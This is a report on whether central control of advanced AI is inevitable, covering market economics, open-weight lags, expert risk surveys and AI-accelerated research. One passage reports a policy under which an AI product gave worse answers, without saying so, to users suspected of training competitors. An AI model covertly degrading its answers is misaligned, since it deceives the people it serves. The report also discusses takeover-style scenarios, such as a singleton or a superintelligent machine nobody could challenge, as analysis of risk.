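# Is central control of advanced AI inevitable, and do predictions of it help bring it about?

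## What central control of AI means, and what it would take for it to be inevitable

Central control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that one actor, or a very small number, decides how to build, release and use the most capable AI systems. Many people who work on AI expect this. Some expect a few companies to hold control, while others expect a single government or research programme to hold it. Critics reply that the outcome depends on choices nobody has made yet, and that telling the public that central control is inevitable makes it more likely. Part of this dispute is about economics and politics, but much of it arises because people use "control" and "inevitable" in several senses without noticing.

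### Models, developers, compute and open weights

The AI models discussed here are very large sets of numbers, called parameters or weights, plus the software that runs them. During training, computers repeatedly adjust these numbers while processing huge amounts of text, code and images. A developer here means an organisation that does this training at the highest level, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini) or Anthropic (Claude). A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so it can lose that status when more capable models appear.

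Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, used to train and run AI models. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a small number of firms in the United States and China produce the most capable models, and those two countries control about ninety per cent of the compute behind frontier systems.

Most leading American developers keep their models' weights private and let customers send requests to the models over the internet. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter the models. One example is Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. British and American government testers tried it on a simulated 32-step break-in to a corporate network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17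 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models (whose safeguards the testers had switched off). It completed the break-in in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. Kimi K3 is clearly behind, but anyone may copy it, and it can do things that very few models of any kind could do a year or two earlier.

### Four things that can be concentrated

A person who says that a few actors "control AI" may have any of these in mind:

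- building: having the compute, data and staff to train a frontier model;
- owning: holding the weights and the right to the income they earn, which brings in investors as well as developers;
- using: being able to put a model to work;
- release authority: the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available.

These often differ. The clearest case is use, since a billion people use models over which three companies make the decisions. *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026), says OpenAI put ChatGPT at a billion weekly users in July 2026. Gulf News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant hits 1 billion users* reports that Google announced a billion monthly users for its Gemini app in August, a figure that is easier to reach because opening the app once in a month is enough. Yet in October three companies drew nearly all the traffic to generative AI websites: ChatGPT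 had 55.7%, Gemini 24.2% and Claude 11.5%. Those shares, which 林 takes from the analytics firm Similarweb, leave out phone apps, but an estimate for assistant apps at the end of May is similar, with no fourth company above 5%.

Wide use of AI gives users a share in control only if they can influence how it affects them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech (2026)*, a study of human rights in the European Union, treats concentrated power as most troubling where the people affected cannot understand a decision, negotiate terms, switch provider or obtain a review. A second product on the market would, at best, let them switch. The study also distinguishes compute, cloud services, data, models, software and distribution as sources of power. Even building AI therefore involves several kinds of power, and a firm may be strong in distribution while its models lag.

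Release authority can also belong to someone who neither built nor owns the model. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person anywhere. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everybody. Anthropic still held the weights, but the power to decide who could use them had moved to the department. Publishing weights has nearly the opposite effect. Moonshot can keep building models, but it cannot recall copies of Kimi K3 from the people who have downloaded them.

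*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control of AI more demandingly, for both companies and their overseers. It requires that identifiable people can in practice detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the system while stopping still helps, and that they are accountable if they fail to do so. By that standard, the paper finds that different groups hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with no structure connecting them. Developers build and decide, outside evaluators can look and warn, and governments can regulate, but only inside their borders. If the paper is right, an industry can be highly concentrated while nobody controls it in this fuller sense. In this report, central control concerns only who decides, not whether they decide well or could stop in time.

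### How concentrated is "central"?

The mildest degree of central control is roughly today's situation, in which a few companies compete. Each makes decisions about its own models, but Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that none can slow the others. Rivalry gives customers and governments some room to play one firm off against another, and it prevents any single decision from setting the direction of the whole field.

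A central project would go further by having one national or international programme take over frontier development, with building, ownership and release decisions under a single chain of command. A national project, however, would centralise control only within its own country. If the United States and China each had one, the world would still have two decision-makers, possibly hostile to each other.

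The most extreme form of central control is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, writes that such an agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, as would a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could challenge, or even a moral code that enforced itself once enough people had adopted it. The members of a singleton could pursue different aims and elect the people who govern them, as citizens of a liberal democracy do. Any singleton could solve global coordination problems such as arms races, but if it turned bad, there would be no neighbouring state to overtake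 it, invade it or take in its refugees.

Control of AI can become concentrated without any AI system malfunctioning. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes power concentration as a systemic risk because it arises from how societies adopt AI, with fewer actors coming to control what AI can do.

### Likely, default and inevitable

The statement "AI will end up under central control" can mean three different things. One is that central control is likely. Another is that it is the default path, meaning it would happen if nobody deliberately tried to change present trends and incentives. The strongest is that it is inevitable, meaning it will happen whatever people now choose.

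Central control of AI could be the default outcome and still be unlikely, if enough people can be expected to resist it. Similarly, gardens become overgrown by default, but most are not overgrown, because people tend them. Central control could also be likely without being the default, for instance if a government deliberately set out to create a central project. In *All Watched Over* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak worries that concentration could be the default path but denies that it is inevitable, and these views are consistent.

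Different evidence also counts against each claim. A single outcome cannot refute a claim of likelihood, since someone who gave central control a 70% chance also gave a 30% chance that it wouldn't happen. Unfavorable changes in the conditions behind the forecast would count against it, such as more developers reaching the frontier, shorter leads between them, or open-weight models closing the remaining gap. So would a poor record on many similar forecasts.

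One could refute the default claim by finding a period in which control spread without anyone trying to spread it, or by showing that deliberate policy produced today's concentration. This is hard because governments and companies already intervene, as with the licensing order of June 2026, both to concentrate control and to spread it. Observers never see the default path by itself, so claims about it rely heavily on economic reasoning and analogy.

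Inevitability is the easiest of the three to refute, at least in principle. It takes only one course of action that people could follow and that would lead to a different outcome, whether or not anyone will follow it. An outcome that several actors could prevent together still depends on their choices, even if none of them could prevent it alone. So the usual reply, that no company or country can change course alone because the others would carry on, may well be true but doesn't establish inevitability. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who think AI developers are in this position, point out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. To defend inevitability, one would have to show that every feasible agreement would fail too.

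The defender should also say what will be concentrated, to what degree and by what date. Without a date, continued competition could never count against the claim. Bostrom's hypothesis that intelligent life from Earth will "(eventually)" form a singleton, the most extreme degree of centralisation, gives no date. But he claims only that it is more likely true than not, and he names developments that could make it less likely, including wider use of cryptography and resistance by people who judge the disadvantages too great.

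### How worried experts are

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to quantify the danger. It is based on a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several anonymous rounds and sees the other members' answers and reasons between rounds. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks. For each one they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Eighty experts claimed expertise in power centralisation, which the study defined as AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups, leading to unequal benefits and greater inequality.

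Power centralisation came fourth in severity, at 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it (dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the order of the top four means very little. The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from centralisation by 2030 at 18.0%, with a 95% interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. "Catastrophic" covered more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or a political disaster such as authoritarian lock-in. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks was picked more often, at 26.8%.

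The 18% is the probability of catastrophic *harm* from concentrated power, so an expert who was sure that central control was coming but thought it mostly benign would have given a low number. It also assumes business as usual, in which organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. This is about as close as a survey can get to asking about the default path. Under a second scenario, with pragmatic and cost-effective measures, the figure fell to 11%. People who thought the outcome was fixed would be unlikely to give two such different answers, although the measures they imagined might make concentrated power less harmful without making it less concentrated. The figure for competitive dynamics, meaning the race among developers and states, fell further, from 16.6% to 7%, so the panel apparently thought the race was easier to fix than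 the concentration of power.

These numbers have some value as a record of what specialists fear, but less as forecasts. The panellists study AI risks for a living, and many may have volunteered because they were worried. Few probably have a track record as forecasters. Saeri and colleagues note that domain experts tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters do, and that the panellists disagreed more about risks with no historical base rate, including power centralisation.

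### Forecasts that change what they predict

Estimates like these are public, and people act on them. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard account of what can follow. He imagines a sound bank in 1932 that is rumoured to be insolvent. Some depositors believe the rumour and queue up to withdraw their money, and others see the queue and join it. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so the run makes the bank insolvent. The people who spread the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof that they were right. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that prompts new behaviour, which makes the belief true.

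In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Biggs (2011) proposes testing whether a prophecy is self-fulfilling by asking if the outcome would change if the belief were different and everything else stayed the same. If the bank had been insolvent from the start, it would have failed whatever its depositors thought, and the rumour would merely have been accurate. Biggs also loosens Merton's requirement that the belief be false, since it is often unclear what was true at the outset. The looser definition fits forecasts about AI better, because few of them are plainly false when they are made. A self-fulfilling forecast, then, is one that comes true partly because somebody made it and others believed it.

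A forecast can also be self-defeating, meaning that it fails partly because people believed it and changed their behaviour. Merton mentions this in a footnote as the "suicidal prophecy". If the rumour about the bank had led the government to guarantee every deposit that same morning, the depositors could have gone home and the bank would have survived.

Neither effect exists where human behaviour makes no difference to the outcome. Merton's example is Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction alters. If central control of AI were inevitable in the strict sense, forecasts of it would not affect the outcome either. His example of a prediction that does affect the outcome is a war that two nations believe to be "inevitable". Each nation interprets the other's moves as aggression and responds with defensive moves of its own, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation helps to bring on the war.

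## How the cost of building frontier models limits the number of developers

The most common economic argument for expecting central control starts from the fact that training a frontier model is very expensive but only has to be paid for once, while serving each additional customer costs little. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, inferred that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than several could.

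### Fixed costs and the number of firms

Suppose, for illustration, that a model costs $3 billion to train and stays competitive for a year, and that serving each user costs $20 a year. A developer with 10 million users must earn $320 from each to break even, while one with 300 million users needs only $30. The smaller developer can match its rival's price only at a heavy loss.

This advantage shrinks as serving costs rise. If each user needs $200 of computing a year, the smaller developer must recover $500 per user and the larger one $210. The smaller firm is still at a disadvantage but might survive by offering something special. Unlike ordinary software, which costs almost nothing to run for another customer, an AI model uses compute for every answer, and an agent that works on a task for hours uses a great deal.

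Economists have a standard formula for the number of firms that such a market can support:

n = √(S/F) − 1

Here n is the number of firms, F is the fixed cost each pays to enter, and S measures the size of the market in money. The formula comes from a model in which identical firms each choose how much to sell, and the price falls linearly as total sales rise. With n firms in the market, each earns S/(n + 1)² before paying its fixed cost, so S is four times what a single seller would earn. Earnings fall this steeply because a newcomer takes customers from the others and pushes the price down for everyone. Firms keep entering until earnings just cover F, and solving S/(n + 1)² = F for n gives the formula.

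If S/F is 36, the market supports five firms. Each earns S/36, which equals F. A sixth firm would cut everyone's earnings to S/49, so all six would lose money. If F quadruples, S/F drops to 9 and only two firms remain.

| Change from the starting point | S/F | Firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36 | 5 |
| Fixed cost quadruples | 9 | 2 |
| Market quadruples | 144 | 11 |
| Both quadruple | 36 | 5 |

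Two assumptions matter a lot for AI. The first is that competition is fairly mild. If firms sell identical products and undercut each other, the price falls to the running cost and nobody recovers F. A second firm that foresees this will stay out, so fierce price competition can leave fewer sellers in the long run, even though it is good for customers now. The second assumption is that every firm has to recover F by selling AI, and several of today's developers don't have to.

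### When firms compete on quality

The formula treats F as given, like the price of a factory. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton argued that in many industries firms determine F. When buyers care about quality or brand, a firm in a larger market has reason to spend more on research or advertising because it can spread the expense over more sales. Its rivals must then spend more too, or lose customers. F therefore rises with S, as in the last row of the table, and the market can grow without adding firms.

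Sutton tested this on twenty food and drink industries in six countries. For plain commodities such as salt and sugar, the lowest concentration a market could sustain fell as the market grew relative to the cost of a plant. For heavily advertised products such as breakfast cereals, a few firms kept large shares even in very large markets.

Sutton's argument about market concentration seems to apply to frontier AI, because many customers move to whichever model is best and developers improve their models largely by spending more on training. Growing demand for AI could therefore pay for bigger training runs at the same few companies. But the argument only sets a minimum for concentration, which can be well short of monopoly. It also requires enough buyers who will pay extra for the best model, and customers satisfied with last year's capability have no reason to do so.

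Vipra and Korinek's view of the AI market changed in a little over a year. In September 2023 they saw OpenAI's GPT-4 as well ahead of other models and thought the market might settle with one or a few producers at the frontier and intense competition behind it. By November 2024, as Korinek and Vipra (2024) report in *Concentrating Intelligence*, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4. The leading models were so close that users comparing answers would prefer the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked only about 58% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months, and many observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Korinek and Vipra took this as evidence that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough.

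They still warn that the market could become more concentrated. Besides economies of scale, they point to economies of scope, meaning that one company can make several models for different uses more cheaply than several companies can. They also worry about tipping, where an early advantage keeps growing until one firm has the market, and about vertical integration, where a model's producer also controls the inputs or the products built on the model.

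The jump to 16 developers is less of a reversal than it looks. By the time those firms had passed the original GPT-4, it scored 1,186 on the ranking that Korinek and Vipra use, and the leading model scored 1,340. That gap means users would prefer the leader to GPT-4 about 71% of the time. Many of the 16 were therefore competing behind the frontier, where the 2023 paper had predicted many competitors. The four close rivals at the top are stronger evidence against a monopoly than the total of 16.

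### What entry costs now

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, estimates that training a new frontier model costs billions of dollars in total. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he adds that enough compute to do so is increasingly scarce, and that the universities whose research made these systems possible can no longer work on the best of them. Konwinski is campaigning for a research commons funded by governments and philanthropists, so he has a reason to stress the barrier. Even he expects that such a commons could not match the budgets of the largest private developers.

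The supply of compute is more concentrated than model-building, because most of the chips come from very few designers and factories. An earlier draft of Korinek and Vipra's paper cites an estimate that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. A newcomer therefore often has to buy chips from the same supplier as its rivals, or rent them from a cloud company that has invested in one of those rivals. Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by November 2024, and Alphabet and Amazon had invested in Anthropic.

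Large companies can also absorb a challenger before it becomes a serious rival. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI in exchange for a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon and Google made similar arrangements with other start-ups that year. Korinek and Vipra describe these as acquisitions by proxy. Such deals reduce the number of independent developers, and the entry formula does not account for them.

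Developers also sign contracts for data-centre capacity years in advance. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and expected annualised revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of that year. Such contracts turn some running costs into fixed ones, because the developer owes the money regardless of how many customers it has. They may also tie up capacity that an entrant would need. But they leave the developer more exposed if demand is lower than expected, and could force a leading company out of the market.

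It is unclear whether the leading developers' revenues will cover such costs. The research firm RedMonk considers the economic outlook for Anthropic and OpenAI uncertain, according to @IT's Japanese news report *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Both companies must grow and charge profitable prices to justify valuations near a trillion dollars, while competing with cheaper models.

### Users who cannot easily leave

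A newcomer that can afford to train a model still has to win users, and users may find it hard to switch. In the Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, Alex Komoroske, the chief executive of the software company Common Tools, describes how this could happen. An assistant that remembers its user's projects, habits and preferences becomes more useful over time. If only the provider holds those memories, a user who moves to a rival has to start again without them. The rival's assistant then has to be better by enough to make up for the lost history. In the entry formula, if three-quarters of users won't move, a newcomer pays the full F to compete for a quarter of S.

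Komoroske accepts that centralised models may be inevitable because of their capital requirements and economies of scale. He objects to bundling the model with storage of people's personal context, which he thinks is avoidable. Many people could share the same computing infrastructure while each kept their own history in a private store that they could take to any provider. He considers an export button insufficient because users would also need to be able to stop others from seeing or analysing their data without permission, and to change services without losing anything.

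The separation looks feasible, since an assistant can receive the relevant parts of a user's history with each request, wherever the history is stored. Keeping that history private is harder, because the computer running the model has to process it. The larger obstacle is that a provider with hundreds of millions of users gains little commercially by making it easy to leave, so portability would probably need either legal requirements or users who insist on it.

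Komoroske gives no figures on how often people switch, and evidence from professional buyers suggests that many of them switch readily. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can send requests to hundreds of models, RedMonk reports that Chinese models went from 4.5% of companies' usage in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. These customers usually keep their own data and can change models with a small edit to their software. However, OpenRouter attracts people who want to compare models, so its figures are weak evidence of how readily someone would leave a chatbot they have confided in for three years.

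A leading developer could also become locked in because more users produce more data, which may improve its model and attract still more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) simulates a market with this feedback loop, varying its strength to look for the conditions under which several competing firms give way to one. The outcome in such a model depends on how strong the feedback is, which a simulation cannot establish for the real market. The close scores at the top of the rankings suggest that the feedback has not yet been strong enough for one developer to pull far ahead.

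### What keeps rivals in the market

Reaching the frontier has become more expensive, but any given level of capability has become much cheaper. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimates that running a model about as good as GPT-4 cost $20 per million tokens (small units of text) three years ago and costs $0.40 now. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla credits open models with much of the fall. These prices are for using a model and don't directly measure the cost of training one. But small companies are training useful models too. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* describes how the start-up Arcee AI risked much of its remaining cash on a 33-day training run and produced a strong open-weight model with far less funding than the big developers have.

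Whether cheap models keep the market open depends on how many buyers are satisfied with them. RedMonk argues that practical usefulness matters more than raw capability, and uses the leading closed models of November 2025 as one marker of "good enough". It estimates that open-weight models reached that level between April and July 2026. If most buyers are satisfied with that level, the developers in Sutton's spending race lose much of their funding. If better models keep making new kinds of work possible, as they have so far, the race continues alongside a market for "good enough" models.

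Followers can also save money through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers, and sometimes the reasoning, of a more capable one. Many people in the industry believe that Chinese developers have relied on distillation, although several of those developers deny it. Distillation lowers F for the follower, but only while a leader exists and lets outsiders query its models. It can help followers keep up, but it is much less clear that it can help them overtake the leader.

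Leading developers have begun to defend themselves against competitors. Anthropic adopted a policy that allowed its product to give worse answers, without saying so, to users who appeared to be training competing systems. Konwinski recounts that the company reversed the policy under criticism from researchers. In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation. The US government has also made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that these last two measures together could increase the Chinese lag, previously three to six months, to about nine months.

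Rivals have also put pressure on prices. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a broad comparison of text models and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). OpenAI and other American companies later cut the prices of some high-end models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert stresses in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Moonshot was competing against Anthropic and OpenAI with far fewer resources.

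Developers of cheap open-weight models have so far gained more usage than revenue. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter were open-weight. But between May and September 2025, closed providers received 96% of the money spent on models there, according to Linux Foundation figures in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The spending figure is about a year older, so the split may have changed. If it hasn't, closed developers still collect nearly all the revenue that could pay for the next training run.

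Open-weight developers often get their money from sources other than their models. Nvidia releases models to encourage sales of its chips, Alibaba does so to bring customers to its cloud, and the Chinese government supports several developers, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion. Such backers can keep a developer in the market even when the entry formula implies that the market can't support it. They can also stop supporting open weights. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models for years, has moved to a closed model called Muse Spark. RedMonk finds that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally grown.

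### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models limit how long a leading developer can charge for a capability that nobody else offers. How long depends on the lag between the leader's models and open ones, which researchers measure in several ways.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model matched its score on a general index of AI progress. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models,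 so the lag behind the best private models could be longer.

The research group Epoch AI combined results from several cybersecurity tests into one score. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That placed it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, released in March, which scored 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, which scored 162. Epoch therefore estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones, but cautioned that some models' scores rest on only a few tests. The best closed models had reached 171 by then.

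Estimates of how far open-weight models lag vary by test, partly because the models are better at some things than others. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are therefore probably the better guide to performance on new tasks.

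None of these measurements shows cost steadily shutting followers out. In Raschka's data, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days behind in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports a cybersecurity lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months for more recent models. The tighter limits on chips and distillation are too recent for these figures to show their full effect.

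Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's listed setup for it needs at least 64 specialised chips. In Mozilla's September figures, the best open-weight model that fitted on a single server scored 10 points below the top one, and the best that fitted on a single chip scored 23 points below. Most people will therefore use the largest open-weight models through a hosting company. However, many hosts can offer the same model, and none can withdraw it from the others.

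### One firm, a few firms or neither

The economics best supports an outcome with a few developers at the frontier and a larger group some months behind. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score of 169 on Epoch's general index, and Google had 166. That three-point gap is smaller than the eight points between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. High fixed costs explain why so few companies reach that level, but not why there should be only one, and these three have so far found enough money to stay close together.

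Going from three developers to one would take a further mechanism. This could be strong feedback from users' data or memories, a price war that only the richest company survived, or a lead that widened because AI was automating research. Control could instead spread well beyond a few firms if most buyers settled for "good enough" models and their developers kept publishing the weights. Computing changed in a similar way when personal computers displaced many mainframes.

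A small number of sellers doesn't prove that they have much power over prices. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's point that efficient firms may have won more customers. But central control is about who makes decisions, and price competition is a poor guide to that. If three companies made the most capable AI models, they could compete so hard that none made a profit, and each would still decide what its own models are allowed to do and who gets to use them.

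These forces set a default path, but policy can change both the size of the market (S) and the cost of entry (F). Export controls raise the cost of entry for Chinese developers, and safety rules can raise it for small developers everywhere. Public funding for compute would lower that cost, and a right for users to move their history to another provider would enlarge the market that a newcomer can reach.

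## Whether AI that speeds up AI research lets one developer pull away

High training costs help explain why so few developers reach the frontier, but those few are close together. One of them might still break away if its AI began to speed up its own research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests how capable and dangerous AI models are, briefly makes this argument in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026). She observes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable. But if AI made research much faster, developers would make far more progress in a few months. A company with a small lead when AI matches human AI researchers could soon have systems vastly more powerful than its competitors'.

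### How a lead in months becomes a lead in capability

Suppose capability is a quantity that doubles at regular intervals, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. If the follower reaches each level L months after the leader, and capability doubles every T months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T)

With a three-month lead, and counting two weeks as half a month, this gives:

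| Capability doubles every | Doublings in three months | Leader is ahead by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| six months | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| month | 3 | 8 times |
| two weeks | 6 | 64 times |

*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's test results, found that the length of coding tasks AI can complete was doubling every 3.5 months. At that pace, a developer with a three-month lead would have AI that can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival's AI can.

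The formula holds the lead at three months while everything speeds up, but the lead could shrink. Suppose the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the follower, and both switch on the same day from doubling every six months to doubling every month. They still grow at the same rate as each other, so the leader stays 1.4 times as capable, but the follower now needs only half a month to reach the leader's present level, instead of three months.

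Cotra's result holds only if the speed-up reaches the leader first. Suppose that a developer moves to monthly doubling only when its own AI passes a certain level. The leader passes that level three months before the follower and doubles three times in the meantime. When the follower reaches that level, the leader is 8 times ahead, and stays 8 times ahead as long as both keep doubling monthly.

Exponential growth, however fast, doesn't by itself support the stronger claim some people make, that a growing divergence between developers is mathematically close to inevitable. Two quantities that grow at the same percentage rate keep the same ratio. For the ratio to keep growing, either the leader must keep growing at a higher percentage rate than the follower, or the rate itself must rise with capability.

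*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when growth would accelerate by itself. The result depends on how much a 1% improvement in AI algorithms increases the flow of further improvements, with researchers and compute held fixed. If the flow rises by more than 1%, growth accelerates, and a leader keeps pulling further ahead of an otherwise identical follower. If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential and the ratio between leader and follower stays constant. If it rises by less, growth slows and the follower gradually catches up.

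They estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on Epoch AI's general capability index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the current figure at about 9%, based on the gains that AI engineers report, but stress that the data and the model are both very uncertain and that the figure has been rising.

Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others. If training has two stages that each use half the compute, cutting one stage's compute to almost nothing only doubles overall efficiency, and further progress depends on the other stage. A leader could greatly extend its lead during a spurt, then lose that gain when followers went through the same spurt.

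### What followers can copy

Followers also learn from the leader. Let g₁ be the leader's growth rate, g₂ the growth rate that the follower achieves through its own research, and x the gap between them, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of their capabilities. Suppose copying adds kx to the follower's growth, since there is more to copy when the leader is further ahead. The gap then changes at the rate

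dx/dt = g₁ − g₂ − kx

and stops changing when

x = (g₁ − g₂)/k

Suppose the leader's capability doubles four times a year, and the follower's own research doubles its capability twice a year. If copying adds two doublings a year for each doubling the follower is behind (k = 2 per year), the gap settles at one doubling. The follower then also makes four doublings a year, so it keeps pace with the leader but remains half as capable.

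| Leader's doublings a year | Follower's own doublings a year | k | Leader ends up ahead by | Lead in time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 times | 3 months |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 16 times | 12 months |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 8 times | 3 months |
| 12 | 6 | 6 | 2 times | 1 month |

The third row is Cotra's case. Both developers do research three times as fast as in the first row, copying is no faster, and the same three-month lead now amounts to a factor of 8. In the last row copying is also three times as fast, and the leader is no further ahead than it was at the start. The size of the lead therefore depends heavily on whether AI speeds up copying as much as research. With steady growth rates, the gap widens without limit only if k is zero. Otherwise it levels off, but this takes time. When k is 2, the gap takes about four months to move halfway to its final value, and a burst of very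 fast progress could be over by then.

Published papers, leaks, distillation and employees who take what they know to a rival all raise k. Stealing a model's weights would close most of the gap at once, but the thief would fall behind again unless it also learned how to build the next model.

Secrecy lowers k. In November 2026 METR published a report on the pace of research at Anthropic, from which the company had removed a good deal of evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that the information was commercially sensitive and that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster.

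A developer that keeps its best models internal lowers k further, because rivals can't train on those models' answers. It may also lower g₂, because rivals can't use the models in their own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, when METR reported, Anthropic was internally using three unreleased models that it had finished training between July and October 2026.

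Nobody has measured k directly. The fairly stable lag of open-weight models suggests that copying still works, but those models mostly follow systems that the public can use.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight open-ended AI research tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The model under test only designed experiments, and the same separate coding agent always carried them out, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

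Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts. The efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

These results probably overstate how close AI is to taking over research. The tasks give quick, clear scores, and the researchers chose the problems in advance. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the two models they tried became roughly half as efficient, although four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. The quality of the final results also improved much more slowly than efficiency, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. So models have mainly become faster at reaching results that a good researcher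 would reach anyway.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no newly invented component in any of 540 final submissions from models. The more efficient attempts mostly combined techniques from the literature, as the human experts' attempts did. This should make a leader's gains easier to match, since its rivals can read the same papers. But a rival can't fully make up for worse experimental judgement by buying more chips. Extra chips let it run more experiments at once, but it still has to wait for one round of results before planning the next.

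Jaffe and Sherburn also put their three-month trend into Cunningham and colleagues' model, an exercise they call a naive extrapolation. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, progress would sustain its own acceleration across most of the range Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, this would happen only in the upper half of the range, and not at all if experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

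In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "leads" when it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Claude either led or collaborated closely on more than 90% of the work, but it was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

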